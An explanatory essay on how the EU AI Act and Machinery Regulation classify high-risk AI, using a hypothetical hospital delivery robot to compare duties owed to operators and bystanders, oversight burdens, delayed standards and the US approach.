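AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs assessment by an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that always need this assessment, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. Simple medical devices that their makers certify themselves are not high-risk, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

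A maker that sells one unit of a model before the AI Act's deadline can keep selling that model afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new surgical robot in 2030 that has never had to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission can also waive requirements that medical device law already covers equally well.

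Whether the AI rules cover a given kind of ease of use depends on the definition of a safety component. The definition includes AI meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and AI whose failure would endanger them. The European Union says that AI intended only for convenience or user assistance has no safety function, but it can still qualify if its failure would be dangerous. In the European Commission's example, AI that makes a gas boiler more efficient is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that schedules the heating is not, because a fault would only leave someone cold or with a higher bill.

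The same reasoning should apply to a robot's announcements. If the robot says it will turn left and then turns right, someone may step into its path. The voice would be a safety component if people rely on it to keep clear, even if the maker advertises it as a friendly extra.

### A robot in a hospital corridor

A hospital might use a wheeled robot to carry meals and linen between its kitchen, laundry and wards. A neural network stops the robot when it recognises people in the camera images. The robot doesn't treat or monitor patients, so it is presumably machinery and not a medical device. Gowling WLG reads the law as requiring an outside body to assess the robot before sale, because the network performs a safety function. In that case, the robot's AI would also be high-risk.

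Annex III treats operators and exposed persons differently. A trained nurse who sends the robot to the laundry from a screen on the ward is an operator. A visitor walking to a patient's room is an exposed person whenever the robot could hit him.

| What the person needs | The nurse | The visitor |
|---|---|---|
| To know where the robot is going and why | The robot must tell her, if it counts as self-evolving (1.1.6) | No duty to tell him |
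| Not to be hit | The robot must detect people nearby (3.3.3) | The same |
| Warning before it sets off | Only for reversing, and only if nothing else keeps people safe (1.2.2, 3.3.1) | The same |
| A way to stop it | Any controls provided must be quick and unambiguous (1.2.2) | No express right to a button that stops it driving |
| To know the remaining dangers | Instructions, with any training she needs (1.7.4) | Warnings, preferably as symbols (1.7.1, 1.7.2) |

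The maker has to show that the robot's screen suits the people who will use it, including a nurse at the end of a night shift. A message such as "Waiting for the lift, then going to the laundry" would probably be enough to explain the robot's plan. Annex III does not specify a test with nurses like the one the FDA expects for medical devices, but a maker would have a much stronger case if fifteen nurses had watched the robot and correctly predicted its next move.

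From August 2028, the additions based on Article 14 should also require the maker to explain the robot's limits, such as difficulty recognising a patient under a white blanket. The nurse may never receive this explanation, because Article 14 concerns the people assigned to oversee the system. If the hospital assigns a supervisor in the basement, the maker can explain all of these limits to the supervisor while the nurse beside the robot learns only how to send it to the laundry.

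The visitor gets physical protection but little explanation. If the robot signals a turn with a sweeping yellow light, the nurse can learn the signal in training. Most people in Schreiter and colleagues' study did not recognise such a light, so the maker could meet its duty to the nurse with a signal that most visitors don't understand.

Section 1.3.7 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation requires makers to adapt their protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress not only to operators but also to people who share a space with a machine without working with it. If tests showed that visitors often froze or stepped the wrong way near a robot, the maker would have to address the problem, perhaps with a clearer signal or a slower robot that leaves more room.

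The robot might stop in front of a bed that staff are rushing to an operating theatre. The supervisor may move it to a safe position if the camera shows enough of the corridor. The instructions must explain how to clear a likely blockage, but the people pushing the bed may never have read them. The provisions on stopping and supervision do not require a handle or button that lets them move the robot themselves. Ambulance crews have the same problem with driverless taxis, although a small robot is easier to push.

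### Oversight on paper

Critics often say that words such as "comprehensible" and "properly understand" are too vague to enforce. Defenders usually reply that one law has to cover everything from chainsaws to humanoids, so technical standards should supply the detail. Annex III also recognizes that some objectives may not be achievable with the state of the art, in which case makers need only come as close as they can. A maker could rely on this by arguing that nobody can yet explain why a learned policy produced a particular movement. A useful standard would specify who must take part in a test and how many of them must predict the robot's next action.

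A company could follow the wording of Article 14 and still have nobody effectively in control. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, an article on the law's treatment of overreliance, argues that a requirement for awareness is hard to enforce. It also argues that the law focuses on providers, the companies that supply AI, and neglects how design and working conditions cause overreliance. The crash in Tempe supports this, because training and a phone ban did not keep Uber's operator watching the road.

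Suppose the hospital's supervisor watches 40 robots, and each sends an alert every 20 minutes. The supervisor would get 960 alerts in an eight-hour shift, with 30 seconds to deal with each one. Even with a course on automation bias and a stop button for every robot, they would probably start approving alerts by habit.

The law gives regulators some grounds to object. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and section 1.1.6 discourages jobs that need long concentration. But these duties fall mainly on the maker, while the hospital decides how many robots one person watches. The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose competent overseers, but the European Union has not told the Commission to carry that duty over into the machinery rules. Member states can set their own rules for using machines, and employers have general duties to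 protect their workers, so the protection will depend partly on the country.

The weaker duties towards bystanders are easier to defend. Nobody can train every hospital visitor, and a robot that reliably detects people protects them even if they are confused, asleep or very young. Protection that works without anyone acting also comes first in the three-step method. However, a visitor may need to understand the robot when detection fails, or when both stop and it is unclear which should go first. A simple duty to signal planned movements to anyone nearby would add little work, since the robot must already signal them to its operators.

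### Rules that arrive before their standards

Makers usually show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which the EU has recognised as meeting its legal requirements. The EU admits that delays in preparing the AI standards are one reason it postponed the high-risk rules. In January 2026, industry groups asked the Commission in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) to postpone the Regulation's cybersecurity requirements. They said the standards for those requirements would not arrive until late 2026, too late for makers to prepare.

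Industry also asked to delay the outside assessment of machines that use AI. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that a delay would create more uncertainty and probably lead to more machines that do not comply with the rules.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) also opposes the 2026 change to the machinery rules. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, published by Social Europe, ETUC describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. ETUC says the change leaves AI safeguards for machines unsettled until August 2028, and warns that standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

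The existing safety requirements still apply in full, as EUROGIP, a French body that studies workplace risks, points out, so "limbo" is too strong a word. Those requirements already include protection against software tampering and a record of safety decisions, though that clause would not give the forklift driver a right to see the record. The AI Act's rules for such products were not due to apply until August 2027, and the 2026 amendment delayed them by a year for medical devices too.

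ETUC has a stronger case when it says that nobody yet knows exactly what the replacement rules will require. The Commission must provide protection "consistent" with the AI Act, but it still has to turn Article 14 into requirements for machines. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act, once those are available. The gap in standards is wider for the hospital robot than for a factory arm. The EU already recognises the ISO standard for industrial robots, but it covers only workplaces closed to the public, and the ISO standard for service robots is unfinished.

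The United States has no comparable general law requiring makers to build robots that people can understand and override. OSHA mainly regulates employers. It has no robot standard, so it relies on general rules, including the duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. For design details, companies look to voluntary standards such as the American version of the ISO robot standard, which become binding if a contract or another law requires them. This approach avoids setting a legal deadline before the technical standards are ready, and it lets engineers update the standards without waiting for legislators. But OSHA protects only workers. Although medical devices and cars have their own federal rules, a visitor hit by a delivery robot in an American hospital would mostly have to rely on a lawsuit.
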